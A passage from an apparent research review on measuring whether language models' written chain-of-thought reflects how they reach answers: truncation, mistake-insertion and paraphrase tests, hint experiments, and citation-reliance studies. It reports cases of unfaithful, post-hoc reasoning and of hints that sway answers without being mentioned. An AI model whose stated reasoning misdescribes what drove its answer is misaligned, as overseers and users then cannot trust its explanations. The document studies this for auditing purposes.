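On LogiQA, written reasoning raised the model's accuracy by only 1 point, but its answers depended on that reasoning more than they did on any other test except AQuA. On HellaSwag, the answers depended on the reasoning about as much as they did on MMLU, and the reasoning lowered accuracy. Lanham and colleagues conclude that reasoning may be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, even when it does not improve performance.

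They are less careful about unchanged answers. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is cut short, they take the missing part to be post hoc, meaning it was written after the conclusion was inevitable. Nearly all the reasoning on ARC Easy would count as post hoc by this test. But the model answers 96% of those questions correctly without reasoning, so most of its answers would be the same whether it used the steps or ignored them.

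The mistake test gives the reasoning more chance to show an influence, much as misleading notes did for Zhao and colleagues. On ARC Easy it changed answers more often than truncation did, although both scores are low. The comparison is rough because up to a fifth of the inserted sentences may not have contained a plausible mistake, which would lower the score. The model also wrote a new continuation each time, so some answers may have changed by chance.

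Two further tests measured only accuracy. Replacing the reasoning with dots removed its benefit, so the extra computing time cannot explain the benefit by itself. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy about the same, which Lanham and colleagues read as evidence that the exact wording does not carry hidden information. That conclusion relies on the unchanged score, but paraphrasing may have corrected some answers and made others wrong.

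Lanham and colleagues then compared how often models of different sizes changed their answers when they used reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger models tend to produce less faithful reasoning.

### Does the measure track use or ability?

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the size comparison with three families of open models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They noticed that some small models favour a particular letter whatever the question. Such a model often gives the same answer with and without reasoning because it can't do the task, and the measure then counts its reasoning as post hoc. To correct for this, they divided the share of unchanged answers by the share of questions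 on which the model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options.

The corrected measure rose with accuracy, which accounted for 74% of its variation (*R*² = 0.74). Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that it measures faithfulness. If it did, a model that solves a task well would almost automatically count as unfaithful.

But the correction itself brings accuracy into the measure. Before the correction, *R*² was only 0.025. Suppose two models each answer every four-option question the same way with and without reasoning. One always picks A, and the other is always right. The original measure is 1 for both. After the options are shuffled, the first model still picks A, so its corrected value is 1/1, or 1. The second still picks the right answer, which keeps its old letter only a quarter of the time, so its corrected value is 1/0.25, or 4. The values differ because the models differ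 in knowledge, not in how much they rely on reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues' own table supports the objection better. Across the eight tests, the correlation between accuracy without reasoning and the truncation score is −0.94. Truncation changes the answer less often on tests where the model has less need of its reasoning. This result fits equally well with a model that ignores reasoning it does not need and a model that uses its reasoning but could have found the answer without it. Bentham and colleagues similarly suggest that capable models may have stored the content of the reasoning steps in their weights.

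Angdembay and colleagues compared a related measure with human judgement on 633 explanations from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of models' explanations that annotators had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The measure removes one step of an explanation at a time and averages the change in the probability of the final answer. Faithful explanations should therefore get higher values, but they tended to get lower ones. The measure scored 0.349 at telling the two groups apart, where 0.5 is chance, with a 95% interval from 0.305 to 0.389. Among correct answers, faithful explanations averaged 0.230 and post-hoc ones 0.405.

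They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while a model that is arguing for an answer it got elsewhere cannot. If so, the redundancy that makes a flat score ambiguous has also reversed this measure, giving lower values to models that really solved the problem. They did not test this directly, and some of the low values may have a simpler cause. If the last sentence of an explanation states the answer, the model can copy it whichever earlier step is missing.

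The labels also have limits, because annotators can't see inside a model and probably knew which answers were correct. Of the explanations they called unfaithful, 69% belonged to wrong answers, and whether the answer was wrong predicted the label better (0.696) than any automatic measure except a language model's ratings. The study also concerns faithfulness rather than use, and a model can depend on every sentence of an explanation that misdescribes how it reached its answer. Angdembay and colleagues accept that removal scores may still help measure how closely an answer depends on the written steps.

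*LIFT* (2025) reports a more sensitive version of the truncation test. The test removes a step and everything after it, including any stated conclusion, and measures how much the log-probability of the answer falls. If the answer has a probability of 0.99 with the full reasoning and 0.60 with the shortened version, the model still gives the same answer, but the score is ln(0.99/0.60), or 0.50. A score of zero is still ambiguous, because the model may have been able to finish the argument without writing it down.

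Researchers have not settled on a replacement. The best detector that Angdembay and colleagues tested was a language model that read the question and the explanation and rated how unfaithful the explanation seemed. It scored 0.830 on correct answers but only 0.679 on wrong ones, where an auditor would most need it to be reliable. Angdembay and colleagues also cite Cox and colleagues (2026), who decoded models' answers from activations before the written reasoning had begun and found large effects when they altered the activations. Together, these two results are better evidence of an early decision than an unchanged answer is, because Cox and colleagues intervened on the model's state before the reasoning.

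### Hints that agree with the first answer

Other experiments add a hint to the question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues used this design with reasoning models in 2025. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, first recorded a model's answer, then picked one of the other options at random and added a hint for it, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured it. They examined only the cases where the model switched to that option.

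The hint always contradicted the model's first answer, so a switch is good evidence that the model used the hint if its answers are otherwise stable. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models and reports that hints moved between 20.2% and 44.6% of answers to the suggested option, depending on the model. These percentages don't measure how many hints the models used, because a model may weigh a hint and reject it, or become more confident in an answer that the hint supports. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) classifies an answer as "aligned" if it matches the hint and the model would have given it anyway. The hint may still have influenced an aligned answer, but the answer alone doesn't show whether it did.

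Repeated runs can reveal a hint's influence, because the model may give the hinted answer more often. *Thought Branches* (2025) extends this approach by restarting the model at different points in its reasoning to find which sentences carry the hint's effect. It notes that a hint shifts the distribution of answers even when the reasoning never mentions the hint.

Repeated runs also help avoid the opposite error, which is crediting a hint with a switch it didn't cause. When Angdembay and colleagues gave their models the hint problems once more without any hint, the models solved 59% of the problems they had first failed. The first failure had often been bad luck, and the models might have switched to the right answer on many of these problems without help. One run with a hint and one without therefore can't show that the hint caused a particular switch, unless the model's answers hardly vary.

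### What a mention proves

If the bus company's model writes that a twelve-minute wait is below the twenty-minute limit, it has plainly used the definition to write this, even if its score stays the same. It could hardly have guessed the number. A vaguer phrase such as "according to the guidelines" would be much weaker evidence, because a model might write it without having processed the rule.

A model's mention of the definition does not prove that the definition determined the answer. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a model may bring up a hint only at the end, to compare it with a conclusion it has already reached. Similarly, a citation does not prove that the model used the source. Wallat and colleagues, whom Jain and Vedam cite, distinguish citations that support a statement from those the model relied on, and found that up to 57% of citations were not ones the model relied on.

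Written reasoning that doesn't mention a hint is also weak evidence that the model ignored it. In at least 80% of the answer switches that Zaman and Srivastava examined, the reasoning did not mention the hint. Studies of this type usually count such reasoning as unfaithful, but they argue that it may only be incomplete. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of these answers, so the reasoning still affected them. Zaman and Srivastava also used causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the rest, and found that some of an unmentioned hint's influence went through the written reasoning.

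Their argument from repeated sampling is weaker. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations from gemma-3-4b-it mentioned the hint was close to 90%. If every explanation were equally likely to mention it, a 13% chance for each would be enough to produce that result, and someone who read a single explanation would usually find no mention. With two other kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference.

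Jain and Vedam had Qwen-3 8B answer 200 questions and list the passages it had relied on, then repeated one of the passages in the prompt. The model answered 58.5% of the questions correctly both with and without the repetition, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.5 to +2.5 points. But it sometimes listed different passages, and its output changed by an average of 0.074 on a scale that combines the listed passages, the answer and the stated confidence.

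Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, describe this result as a shift in the model's internal attribution. Jain and Vedam make no such claim because they recorded only what the model reported. The shift is hard to interpret as a response to the repeated content. The scale cannot go below zero, so a significant difference from zero shows only that some outputs changed. Ross and colleagues did not add an unrelated passage for comparison. In a smaller test, the listed passages changed almost twice as much when the copy was at the front of the prompt as when it was at the end. The duplicate probably affected the model's output, but its position or the longer prompt may explain much of the effect.

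A repeated passage contains nothing new, so one would expect a flat score. Ross and colleagues confirmed this with invented facts, so the models could answer only from the documents. Exact copies and paraphrases did not significantly improve the answers, but documents that presented the same fact in different genres, such as a news report and a blog post, improved correctness by 17% to 47%.

When the score is inconclusive, reading the model's texts can show whether it followed the added information or only mentioned it. In Du and colleagues' study of research proposals, most of those written with the earlier paper described it as relevant, but far fewer credited it with the idea. Only 23 of 165 proposals handled the paper properly throughout, which required crediting it, narrowing their own claim, and naming a contribution that it did not already contain.

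They then had a model revise 240 proposals that annotators had judged to need correction. Without the earlier paper, it corrected 11.7% of them. With the paper and an explicit statement of what the paper had established, it corrected 39.1%. It corrected 72.2% when it had the same information and a procedure for first comparing each claim with a passage from the paper, then checking what remained of the contribution, and only then editing the text. Many of the failures with the paper but without the procedure therefore came from how the model applied the paper, since the prompt already contained everything it needed.
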